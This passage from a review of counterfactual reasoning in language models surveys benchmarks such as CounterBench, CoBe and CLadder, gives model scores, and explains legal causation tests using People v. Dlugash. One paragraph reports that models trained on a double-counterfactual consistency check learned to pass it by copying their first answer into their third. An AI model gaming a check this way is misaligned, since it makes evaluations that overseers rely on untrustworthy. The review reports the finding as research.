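- *Conditional* questions also report that some other event was observed.
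- *Backdoor* questions involve an event that causes both the one being changed and something later.

Half of the correct answers are "yes", so guessing gives 50%.

CounterBench mainly tests whether a model can follow the consequences of an intervention through a long chain of events, and very little of it needs abduction. The rules are deterministic and stated in the question, so a solver can usually change the event and work forwards. In a conditional question, the observation gives an event's value directly, so there is nothing to infer. The backdoor questions come closest to needing abduction, because learning that an event happened is evidence that its cause happened too. But in the sample question from Chen and colleagues, the next event needs both the cause and the event being removed, so the removal prevents it whether or not the cause happened.

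Models from 2024 and earlier did badly even at this. With no special instructions, GPT-4o scored 52.8%, DeepSeek-V3 51.9% and Claude 3 Sonnet 51.6%. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five types. Gemini 1.5 Flash did best, at 68.0%. The other models tested were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of GPT-3.

Chen and colleagues then tried CausalCoT, a prompting method from CLadder's creators that tells a model to extract the causal graph, identify the type of question and write the problem formally. They conclude that it doesn't significantly improve counterfactual reasoning. This conclusion is surprising because GPT-4o's score rose by 23 points to 75.8% and DeepSeek-V3's by 22 points to 74.2%, although some weaker models gained nothing. In 86% of the remaining errors, the model worked out the consequences incorrectly, usually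 after extracting the causal relations correctly.

Their own method, CoIn, gives the model a search procedure to follow. The model lists the causal relations and known facts, infers whatever else must have been true, and replaces the rule for the event that the question changes. It then looks for an event whose causes it already knows, works out whether that event happens, and repeats this until it reaches the event the question asks about. Finally, it checks the value from every step against the rules. If one doesn't match, it can return to that step.

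| Model | No special instructions | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 | 89.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6 | 59.0 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 59.8 | 79.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.6 | 49.1 | 58.9 |

Two Gemini 1.5 models also did better with CoIn on CLadder's counterfactual questions, scoring 79%, compared with about 65% with CausalCoT. Gains this large from instructions alone suggest that the models could already do each step but didn't do them in order unless told to. If so, the near-chance scores are a poor predictor of how well reasoning models would do, since those models write out their steps without being asked. The gains don't show that CoIn improves abduction, because CounterBench hardly tests it.

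### Which step goes wrong?

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, split the task into four stages and tested each separately. They added causal labels to 11 existing datasets covering text, images, mathematics and code, including CRASS and the one using unfamiliar number bases. At each stage they gave the model the correct answers to the earlier stages, so that earlier mistakes couldn't affect the result.

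In one example, a student from a low-income family had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. The model first identifies the variables: the cause (tutoring), the outcome (the score), a background condition (family income) and a mediator, meaning something through which the cause affects the outcome (study time). Next, it draws the causal graph. It then identifies the change, that the student gets tutoring, and finally infers the new study time and score.

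Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL and two Llama 4 models. The models drew the graph well, with F1 scores mostly above 90, and were also good at identifying the change, but they had more trouble inferring its consequences. GPT-5's scores for the new outcome ranged from 88.0 on CRASS to 69.4 on a dataset about writing code. Llama 4 Scout's ranged from 63.5 to 39.2 on the same two datasets.

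Yang and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to identifying the variables and to this final reasoning step, and which is harder depends on the model. Llama 4 Scout could usually name the original outcome but did much worse at inferring the new one. GPT-5 inferred the changed mediator more accurately than it had identified the original mediator on all 11 datasets. Once it had the correct graph, it often reasoned about the change more accurately than it had read the case.

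None of the four stages is abduction. Yang and colleagues compute the new score as

Y<sub>x′</sub> = f<sub>Y</sub>(x′, f<sub>M</sub>(x′, z), z)

where x′ is the changed cause, z is the background condition, f<sub>M</sub> gives the mediator and f<sub>Y</sub> gives the outcome. In the example, this comes to nine hours of study and a score of 85. The student's actual score of 78 appears nowhere in the formula. Another low-income student who had scored 40 without tutoring would also get a predicted 85, which is the average-student mistake from Joe's case. The study is informative about how models build and use causal graphs, but its final stage, as defined, measures reasoning about interventions.

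Some of the labels are also debatable. Prompting models to reason step by step generally raised their scores, but a more elaborate method that explores several lines of reasoning sometimes did worse. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overthinking and give the example of a marathon runner who collapses. The mediator is labelled as dehydration, but the model suggested overexertion or lack of training. Nothing in the one-sentence description favours dehydration, so the label is a guess, and the model was marked down for not matching it.

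### Rewriting a story

Most of these tests have a single correct answer, which makes them easy to score but unlike most real accounts of what happened. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues ask models to rewrite a short passage as it would have read if one fact had been different. Their 2,377 scenarios average 38 words and cover subjects from medicine to engineering. Each comes with three wordings of the request and a list of which facts should change and which should stay the same.

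The benchmark separates a counterfactual edit from an associational one, in which the model writes whatever usually goes with the new fact. In one passage, a professor has noticed that the night sky is always clear after a drive with classical music. Last night the professor drove in silence, and clouds hid a rare comet. In a counterfactual edit where the professor played music, the clouds should stay, since music doesn't affect the weather. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead treated the coincidence as a cause and wrote that the sky remained clear.

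CoBe's scenarios depend more on the facts of the case than CounterBench's questions do, because the rewritten passage has to preserve everything the change wouldn't affect. But the original passage usually states those facts, so there is often little to infer. In one exception, a woman walks east across the Brooklyn Bridge at 8 a.m. with the sun in her face. If she had crossed at 6 p.m., the sun would have been behind her. The passage doesn't say where the sun is in the evening, and Llama 3 8B left it in front of her.

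The three strongest models scored similarly, with GPT-5.4-Pro at 55.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 52.4%. Gemma-27B, a much smaller open model, reached 48.5%. Phi-4 scored 43.9%, and Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B scored between 33% and 37%. The most common error was changing something the edit shouldn't have affected. The models did particularly badly on scenarios where two things were correlated but neither caused the other.

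Many of these errors are backtracking, which isn't always a mistake. In one passage, high carbon content makes steel brittle, and the steel fractures during forging. Asked what would have happened if it had not fractured, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the carbon content was within normal limits. Raghavan and colleagues count this as wrong, because an intervention on the fracture can't change the carbon. In their reference answer, the steel is still brittle but did not fracture "despite this". That convention suits assigning blame, but Claude's answer would be reasonable as a diagnosis.

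Raghavan and colleagues reply that misunderstanding the request can't explain the failures, because scores barely changed across the three wordings. However, none of the wordings includes an instruction to leave earlier events unchanged, so the model could give all three the same backtracking reading.

At least one of the official answers is hard to defend on any reading. In one passage, someone attending a morning ceremony at a temple hears that parking fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. GPT-5.4-Pro wrote that the person would have left after sunrise if parking had been plentiful all morning. The official answer is that the person would still have left before sunrise because the ceremony was in the morning. But the passage gives no specific time for the ceremony, and parking is the only reason it suggests for leaving so early.

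The grading was also strict. Claude Opus 4.7 judged every answer, and Raghavan and colleagues compared its verdicts on 100 of them with the majority view of three human experts. The two disagreed on 23 answers, 21 of which the humans accepted and Claude rejected. The agreement figures imply that the humans accepted 67 of the answers and Claude only 48. Raghavan and colleagues attribute some of the difference to mistakes by the humans, who lacked specialist knowledge or overlooked a wrong connecting word. The humans were also unanimous on only 65 answers. A score near 54% therefore means that frontier models often gave answers outside CoBe's rules, but most people might call considerably fewer of their answers wrong.

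### Results on newer models

Repeating an old test is the best way to check whether older scores still apply. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) does this with newly generated CLadder questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 55.5% overall and 52.1% on deterministic counterfactuals, where fixed rules determine every event. GPT-5.2 scored 76.3% and 62.2%. The GPT-5.2 scores are for its plain configuration, which the study lists separately from a medium setting, so the model may be able to score higher.

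GPT-5.2 also got 94.2% on questions about the average effect of a treatment, which are about intervention. The gap between that score and 62.2% fits the view that counterfactuals are harder, but other results fit it less well. GPT-5.2 got 82.4% on questions about how a treatment affected the people who received it, which also belong to Pearl's counterfactual level. Its lowest score was 50.7%, on questions about collider bias, which don't involve imagining a different past. Collider bias is a misleading correlation that appears when one looks only at cases that share a common effect.

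The clearest tests of abduction are still the paired problems from Vashishtha and colleagues, but the strongest models they tested, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from 2025. CoBe tested models from the first half of 2026, but it usually requires less abduction and its grading is more open to dispute. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 infer hidden facts from what happened.

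## Suppositions that contradict what a model has learned

CounterBench's invented events keep a model's knowledge of the world out of the test, but most real counterfactual questions need that knowledge. To work out what people would feed their cats if cats were vegetarians, a model has to set aside the fact that cats eat meat but still use almost everything else it has learned about cats, food and pet owners.

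In a structural causal model, this would mean replacing one equation, but a language model has no separate equation for what cats eat. Its training text usually pairs feeding cats with words like "fish", and a few words of supposition in the prompt have to outweigh that association. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) reviews research that attributes most of the drop in performance on counterfactual premises to this conflict. That research also suggests that larger models often favour stored knowledge over contrary information in the prompt.

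### Vegetarian cats

Models make four main kinds of error when a question's premise contradicts what they have learned: they ignore the premise, follow surface word cues, change more facts than the premise requires, or contradict themselves. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) ran an early test of the first two in *Counterfactual reasoning*. They gave five models sentences about what families would feed cats if cats were vegetarians, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to "fish" and "cabbages" as the next word.

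A model that prefers "fish" has ignored the premise. On a large set of generated sentences, GPT-3 preferred the counterfactual ending 71% of the time, while the four older or smaller models ranged from 34% to 67%. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) found the same failure in questions that take several steps to answer, where models often relied on stored knowledge alone. Simple extra training did little to fix this and often damaged their stored knowledge.

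A model can also choose "cabbages" just because "vegetarians" appears nearby. To check for this, Li and colleagues began the second sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" correct again. GPT-3's preference for the counterfactual ending fell from 71% to 28%, but RoBERTa's fell only from 61% to 57%, so most of RoBERTa's apparent success came from word association. GPT-3 was also influenced by word association. On a smaller set of sentences from a psychology experiment, its preference fell only from 69% to 56%.

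An answer in which dogs have also given up meat changes more than the premise requires. The CoBe example in which a professor's choice of music cleared the sky is similar. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the problem in medicine. Six models had to make a minimal change to a clinical case that would alter the correct answer, and only 228 of their 900 attempts were valid. About a quarter of the invalid attempts changed the case too broadly, but more than half changed too little and left the correct answer the same.

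A model asked to suppose that cats are vegetarian might answer that they would live on cabbages and then, when asked about mice, that cats would eat as many mice as ever. Someone who sees only the answer about mice may not notice anything wrong.

Stored knowledge can help as well as interfere. Li and colleagues found that the more firmly a model associated cats with fish, the more strongly it tended to prefer "cabbages" under the supposition. They suggest that models may have seen well-known facts more often in training, including in counterfactual sentences. If so, models succeed partly by remembering similar suppositions.

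Newer models still have this difficulty. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and four other recent models were all far from perfect on open-ended questions with long chains of consequences. They did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the mechanisms are more stable.

### Forty policies and an overlooked "not"

In a study of Israeli daycare centres, parents picked up their children late more often after the centres began fining them for it. A likely reason is that the fine turned a moral obligation into a service parents could buy. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) used this and 39 other policies to test whether models do worse when the evidence contradicts common expectations. Peer-reviewed research had measured the effect of each policy. He classed 13 of the findings as obvious, 6 as ambiguous and 21 as counter-intuitive.

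For 26 policies, the models had to say whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. The questions about the other 14 were yes-or-no. GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, giving 8,000 answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the three-way questions.

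| Prompt | All 26 policies | 8 counter-intuitive policies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53.3 | 64.7 |
| Think step by step | 93.1 | 83.8 |
| Fill in a structured analysis | 94.0 | 85.0 |
| Some analysts see no effect | 34.2 | 41.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy, compared with asking the question directly, by 26.7 percentage points on obvious policies but by only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. In He's statistical model, it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 for obvious policies and about 5 for counter-intuitive ones. He attributes the smaller gain to the reasoning starting from the intuitive answer, which later steps only partly overcome.

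The published figures imply that models answering directly, without reasoning, got only about 70–73% of obvious policies right, hardly more than the 70% for counter-intuitive ones. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that models answer from intuition when they don't reason, because they should then do much better on obvious policies.

Another possible explanation is that the models overlook a word in the question. The question is what would have happened if the policy had *not* been implemented, so the correct answer is the reverse of the policy's effect. A model that overlooks the "not" will give the wrong answer for a policy with an obvious effect. But if it has also wrongly learned that fines reduce lateness, it will correctly answer "decrease" for fines, because its two mistakes cancel out. Step-by-step reasoning could correct the overlooked "not" in both cases, which would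 make the obvious answers right and the answer about fines wrong. He reports that when the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the errors were "decrease", which fits either explanation. Asking the same models whether each policy raised or lowered the outcome would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The question also doesn't specify a comparison. Without the fines, lateness would have been lower than it was with them, but probably about the same as before they were introduced. A model that answered "no significant change" could have been making the comparison with the period before the fines.

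The odds figures also mix question formats. All the obvious policies had three-way questions, while 13 of the 21 counter-intuitive ones had yes-or-no questions. The correct answer to every yes-or-no question was "no", and the models got 98.7% of them right, so step-by-step reasoning could add almost nothing to their accuracy. The 26.7 and 13.8 point gains avoid this problem because they come only from three-way questions, but the smaller gain is based on just eight policies.

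He also calls intuitiveness the dominant factor, because differences between individual policies accounted for about two-thirds of the remaining variation in the statistical model. That shows only that some policies were much harder than others. Across all prompts, accuracy on the three-way questions was 68% for obvious policies and 69% for counter-intuitive ones.

The errors were stable across repeated answers, so taking the most common of ten raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive three-way questions only from 69% to 72%. A study's citation count made no detectable difference to accuracy, and the models got even the famous daycare study right only 39% of the time. GPT-5.2 was the exception, scoring 94.5% on the counter-intuitive policies and 94.3% on all 26. For comparison, three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine got 63–65% of all 40 policies right.

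### Causes the question leaves out

People and models can also differ in how much they read into a question. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 university students on 11 questions about two independent causes of one effect. The questions gave no base rates or causal strengths, so they had no correct numerical answers. Dettki and colleagues instead looked for the assumptions behind each set of answers by fitting the formula

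P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m<sub>1</sub>)<sup>C<sub>1</sub></sup>(1 − m<sub>2</sub>)<sup>C<sub>2</sub></sup>

where C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> are 1 when a cause is present and 0 when it is absent, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect.

Most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient and gave little weight to unmentioned ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to the extreme of this pattern, with strengths near 1 and b near 0. The students gave unmentioned causes more weight.

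The value of b affects abduction. Suppose that a speeding car skids on a road with no ice, and that speeding and ice are the only causes mentioned. If b is 0, the car would certainly not have skidded at a lower speed. If b is 0.2 and speeding has a strength of 0.8, there is a 24% chance that an unmentioned cause would have made the car skid anyway. Setting b to 0 suits CounterBench, whose rules are complete, but it would produce overconfident answers about a real accident.

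It also affects which answers count as biased. If a car skids and there turns out to have been ice, there is less reason to suspect speeding, an inference known as explaining away. Most models adjusted strongly for this, while the students adjusted by only about 10 percentage points. Suppose ice and speeding are each present half the time. If they are the only causes of skids and either one always causes a skid, speeding should be 50 points less likely when there was ice than when there wasn't. With the values of 0.2 and 0.8 above, the difference should be only 27 points. Some of the students' apparent bias may therefore be reasonable caution. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts didn't specify whether to consider unmentioned causes.

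They also replaced the variable names with random strings and added irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers varied considerably unless it reasoned step by step.

### Familiar games with new payoffs

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules of two well-known games. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 4 points each and two who defect get 2 each. If only one defects, that player gets 6 and the other gets 1. In any single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. The paper changes either the names of the moves or the payoffs. The new payoffs are those of a Stag Hunt, where the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate.

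The models were three generations of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.7 and 4), DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. New names mainly disrupted Mistral Large, while new payoffs revealed larger differences between models. Many models moved towards cooperation in the Stag Hunt, but Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 remained cautious.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 and Llama may have cooperated in the Stag Hunt out of habit rather than because they understood the new payoffs, since they had already cooperated with copies of themselves in all 16 rounds of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Playing safe isn't necessarily a mistake, because a player who expects the other to play safe should do the same.

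Rock-Paper-Scissors gives a clearer test. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the stakes whenever rock met paper. In the ordinary game, the safest strategy is to play each move a third of the time. With the new stakes, the safest strategy is to play scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. Many models still played each move about a third of the time, which would lose an average of about two-thirds of a point per round to an opponent who always played paper. The move frequencies are better evidence than the models' near-zero total scores, because two perfect players would also average zero.

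### Checking answers against each other

Most of these tests need an answer key, but researchers can do without one by checking whether a model's answers agree with each other. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this internal consistency from external validity, which means agreement with the truth.

One consistency check uses the probability that an outcome would happen with a cause and would not happen without it. If X affects Y only through C, and neither X nor C ever prevents what it normally causes, then under the check's assumptions the probability for X and Y is the probability for X and C multiplied by the probability for C and Y. A model that gives 0.8 and 0.5 for the two links should therefore give 0.4 for the whole chain. An answer of 0.6 would be inconsistent. Finding this inconsistency doesn't require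 knowing the true values, but it does require knowing the causal graph.

A model can be consistent but wrong, as in Maasch and colleagues' example of a model whose answers are that 12 is not divisible by both 2 and 3 and that it is not divisible by 6. A model can also be valid but inconsistent if each estimate is close enough to the truth but the estimates differ too much from each other. On a maths word problem, errors increased with the complexity of the causal path for every model tested except o1.

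*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes the premise and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. For the lunch order with the hidden fee, it would calculate the bill for six trays, then for 11, then for six again. The model passes if its first and last answers match.

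Lin and colleagues applied this check to six small open models, generating new responses until the two answers matched. This took about four attempts on average. Accuracy improved on altered school maths problems, except for Qwen models on one of the two sets. On altered programming problems, only the Llama models improved.

A model can pass this check without following the premise. The check ignores the middle answer, so a model would pass if it disregarded both changes and gave the six-tray bill three times, or if it gave an absurd bill for 11 trays. The model normally writes all three answers in a single response, so it can also copy the first into the third. Lin and colleagues found that models can learn this shortcut when training rewards them for passing. They recommend stopping training early or, for a stricter check, generating each answer in a separate response where the model is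 given only the previous answer.

A failure can also be misleading. In some of the examples Lin and colleagues examined, the model failed because it reversed the change incorrectly. The program also compares answers as text, so it can treat the same number written in two formats as a mismatch.

### Unclear premises and unfamiliar formats

Some poor scores may be due more to ambiguous questions than to the models. Lin and colleagues illustrate counterfactual reasoning with the question "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" The intended answer is presumably no, since 2 is the only prime divisible by 2. But 6 is still twice 3, and therefore divisible by 2, unless the rest of arithmetic also changes. This is Goodman's problem of which facts to hold fixed. A model that answers "yes" may have ignored the premise, or it may have accepted the premise and kept the multiplication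 tables unchanged.

Tests also differ in how they require a model to treat a false premise. *CRiT-QA* (2026) describes two earlier datasets. In CREPE, a model has to notice and correct a false assumption, while in IfQA it has to accept the assumption and reason from it. A habit of correcting false premises would help on CREPE and hurt on IfQA, so a fair prompt has to make clear whether the model should correct the premise or accept it.

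The format of a prompt can affect performance even when the premise is clear. Qwen models did much worse on one set of altered maths problems when Lin and colleagues included two worked examples in the prompt. When the prompt gave instructions for the double counterfactual check but no examples, the models did better than with no special method.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) anticipated the objection about unclear premises by pairing each of their 11 altered tasks with a simpler question to check that the model had understood the new rule. Besides the base-9 sums, the tasks included chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. For base 9, they asked the model for the whole number that follows a given one, such as 10 after 8. A model that gets this right but adds incorrectly has probably not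 misread the instruction.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the originals. This gap supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the models' skills depended partly on familiar conditions. Lack of practice is a plausible reason for the gap, since people who understand base 9 would also make more mistakes in it than in base 10.

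Neither objection explains much of the result in Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the prompts stated the payoffs and invalid moves were too rare to matter.

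## But-for causes and actual causes

Courts usually start with the but-for test for causation, under which a fact is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. If a speeding car breaks a pedestrian's leg, and the pedestrian would have escaped injury had the car kept to the speed limit, speeding was a but-for cause of the broken leg. The test works in most cases but gives clearly wrong answers in others, and lawyers and computer scientists have developed more elaborate tests for those cases.

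In a structural causal model, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if both actually happened and there is another value x′ for which

[X ← x′] ¬φ

This means that φ would not have happened if an intervention had set X to x′, with the background factors as they actually were.

### Where the but-for test fails

The but-for test misses causes in cases of overdetermination, where two or more causes are each enough to produce the outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes an arsonist who drops a lit match in a dry forest where lightning also strikes a tree. If either alone would have burned down the whole forest, then neither is a but-for cause, because the forest would still have burned without it. Under the test, the arsonist would be cleared of causing the fire because lightning happened to strike.

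The test also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause produces the outcome and stops a backup from doing so. The standard example is the earlier one in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, and her throw is not a but-for cause. This failure is worse than the one in the forest fire example, because Suzy's rock clearly broke the bottle.

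Preemption can also occur in lending decisions. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has a low score, applies and the bank rejects her. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still rejected her. If she had had a higher score, the bank would still have rejected her, because it would not have checked the score. Neither her gender nor her credit score is a but-for cause of the rejection, although her gender is obviously the reason for it.

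Omissions raise a different problem, because the but-for test counts too many of them as causes. *A Causal Model Checker for Legal Cases* (Liepiņa, de Lima and colleagues, 2026) lists omissions among the situations that the test can't handle, but the test handles the paper's own example well. In an Italian case, parents refused chemotherapy for a child with leukaemia, and the child died. In the paper's model, the child would have lived if the parents had consented, so their refusal is a but-for cause. But if a neighbour or a passing stranger could have changed the parents' minds, that person's failure to try was a but-for cause too.

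### A necessary part of a sufficient set

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test mainly to deal with overdetermination. Under this test, a fact is a cause if some set of actual conditions was enough for the outcome and would not have been enough without that fact. The match and the dry forest were together enough for a fire, but the dry forest alone was not, so the match is a cause. The lightning is a cause for the same reason, and neither has to be necessary for the fire itself.

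Liepiņa and colleagues express the test in logic. For a single fact A, it requires a set S of other facts such that:

- A and everything in S are actually true
- A and S together guarantee the outcome
- S does not guarantee the outcome without A

In the plain version of the test, "guarantee" means that the outcome occurs in every situation that fits the equations. Under this definition, a correlation can be counted as a cause. In American lawsuits, tobacco companies suggested that a genetic predisposition might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. The judges rejected that model. If it were true and the predisposition always had both effects, everyone who smoked would have the predisposition and get cancer. Smoking would then guarantee cancer and pass the test, even though it had no effect on whether people got cancer.

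There are two ways to repair this. An interventionist version of the test sets the facts from outside before checking what they guarantee, which breaks the link between smoking and the predisposition. A stepwise version requires a chain of true facts from the cause to the outcome, in which each fact appears in the equation for the next and is a NESS cause of it. Smoking fails this version because it doesn't appear in the equation for cancer.

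### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005 after a counterexample. Halpern's 2015 version is simpler than both. In it, X = x, where X may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: There is a different setting x′ of X, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
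- AC3: No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that an analyst may also hold a set of other variables, W, at their actual values. If W is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test, so any single fact that is a but-for cause is also an actual cause. AC3 removes irrelevant additions. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" should not count as another cause.

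For the broken bottle, the model needs variables for whether each rock hits. Billy's rock didn't hit, so an analyst can freeze "Billy's rock hits" at false. The bottle then survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whichever variables the analyst freezes. In the bank example, the analyst freezes the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check. A male applicant who had not failed a check would have received the loan, so gender is an actual cause and the credit score is not.

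The analyst imagines that Suzy doesn't throw and that Billy's accurate rock still misses. Holding Billy's miss fixed rules out the backup route, so the analyst can check whether the outcome depended on Suzy's throw through the route that events actually took. This scenario may seem odd, but it isn't a prediction of what would have happened without Suzy's throw. Billy's rock would then have hit and produced the same outcome, so an actual cause can make no difference to whether the outcome happens.

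The 2001 and 2005 definitions also let an analyst set other variables to values they never had, such as Billy not throwing. This made it easy to show that Suzy's throw was a cause, but the same method worked for Billy's throw, so the definitions needed a further condition to rule his out. Halpern allowed only actual values, which made that condition unnecessary. His reason was that people who blame Suzy point to what really happened: her rock hit and Billy's didn't.

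The modified definition gives a different result for the forest fire. Removing only the match or only the lightning doesn't prevent the fire, no matter which other variables are held fixed. Removing both does, so the pair is the actual cause. Halpern calls each member "part of a cause" and notes that people often mean this when they call something a cause in everyday speech.

The NESS and Halpern–Pearl approaches are more similar than they seem. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gave conditions under which a version of the NESS test is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition of the time. All the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered met those conditions.

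*Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) extends freezing beyond physical events to formal models of debate, where arguments attack and defend one another. An argument may support a conclusion while also disabling a backup defence of it. Removing the argument re-enables the backup, so the conclusion survives and the argument fails the but-for test. Freezing the backup in its disabled state shows that the conclusion did depend on the argument.

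### Two gunmen and one death

The main example that Liepiņa and colleagues use is *People v. Dlugash*, a New York case. In their summary, Joe Bush fatally shot Michael Geller in 1973, and Melvin Dlugash then fired several shots into the body. Their equations are:

- Geller dies = Bush kills or Dlugash kills
- Bush kills = Bush shoots
- Dlugash kills = Dlugash shoots and Bush has not killed

Each man shoots if he decides to. The table shows what the equations give under different changes.

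| Change | Bush kills | Dlugash kills | Geller dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bush doesn't shoot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bush doesn't shoot, "Dlugash kills" frozen at false | No | No | No |
| Dlugash doesn't shoot | Yes | No | Yes |

Bush's shot is not a but-for cause of Geller's death, because if Bush doesn't shoot, Dlugash's shots kill Geller. But if we hold "Dlugash kills" at its actual value, false, Geller survives when Bush doesn't shoot, so Bush's shot satisfies AC2. It also satisfies AC3 because it is a single fact.

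Dlugash's shot fails AC2 because Bush still kills Geller if Dlugash doesn't shoot, and freezing other variables at their actual values doesn't prevent the death. Those variables are "Bush shoots" and "Bush kills", which are both true, and "Dlugash kills", which is false.

The plain NESS test wrongly counts both shots as causes. In these equations, Dlugash's shot guarantees that Geller dies, since either Bush has already killed him or Dlugash does. The stepwise version correctly counts only Bush's shot, because a causal chain runs from it through "Bush kills" to the death. A chain from Dlugash's shot would have to pass through "Dlugash kills", which never happened.

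### Was Geller already dead?

The equations fit the summary, but it misdescribes the case. In the summary, Geller was dead before Dlugash fired, and Bush was convicted of murder. Jasen (1977), writing for New York's highest court in *People v Dlugash*, records that Bush pleaded guilty to manslaughter in the first degree.

The main dispute at Dlugash's trial was whether Geller was already dead when Dlugash shot him. Dlugash told the police he had fired about five shots into Geller's head and face, two to five minutes after Bush shot him in the chest. Two prosecution doctors testified that either chest wound would have killed Geller without prompt treatment, but that his chest might have taken five to ten minutes to fill with blood. A defence expert thought he might have died very quickly. None of the three could say whether Geller was alive when Dlugash fired. The prosecution had therefore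 failed to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he was alive, but nobody had proved that he was dead. Jasen wrote only that Geller "may have already been slain".

This uncertainty affects the causal answer. Suppose that Geller was alive and that Dlugash's shots killed him before the chest wounds could. The equations would then be:

- Dlugash kills = Dlugash shoots
- Bush kills = Bush shoots and Dlugash has not killed

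Freezing "Bush kills" at false now makes Dlugash's shot an actual cause of death, while Bush's shot is not one whichever variables are frozen. A third model, in which both sets of wounds contributed, would match the autopsy report, which attributed the death to multiple bullet wounds of the head and chest. A computer can apply the definition correctly to any of these models, but someone has to choose the model, and that choice depends on a fact the medical experts couldn't establish.

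Dlugash's conviction was also less settled than the summary suggests. The jury found him guilty of murder, and an appeal court overturned the verdict. Jasen's court agreed that the murder conviction could not stand, but held that the evidence supported attempted murder, for which it was enough that Dlugash believed Geller was alive. Two years later, in *Dlugash v. People of State of NY*, federal judge Nickerson (1979) ruled that the attempted murder conviction violated due process. The trial judge had invited jurors to presume an intent to kill once they decided that Geller was alive, and no evidence showed that he was. Nickerson ordered Dlugash's release unless the state granted a new trial within sixty days. Liepiņa and colleagues cite Nickerson's decision for the facts of the case.

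Jasen also remarked that a homicide case seldom depends on which of several attempts succeeded. People who join in a killing are normally all liable, whoever fired the fatal shot. The question mattered here only because the trial judge had refused to let the jury consider whether Dlugash had helped Bush.

### The same tests on other cases

Liepiņa and colleagues wrote a program that takes a set of equations, the actual facts and a suspected cause, and checks whether the suspected cause meets each definition. They ran it on six cases, including the leukaemia, tobacco and Dlugash cases. In their version of an English asbestos case, a man worked for three companies, and exposure at any two was enough to cause his fatal cancer. In an Alabama case, a driver hit someone without braking, but the brakes were defective and would have failed anyway. In a war-crime example, a soldier shoots a prisoner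 on the orders of a sergeant who has promised to do it if the soldier refuses.

The but-for answers below follow from their equations, and their program computed the rest.

| Suspected cause | But-for | Plain NESS | Stepwise NESS | Modified Halpern–Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's asbestos | No | Yes | Yes | Only as part of a pair |
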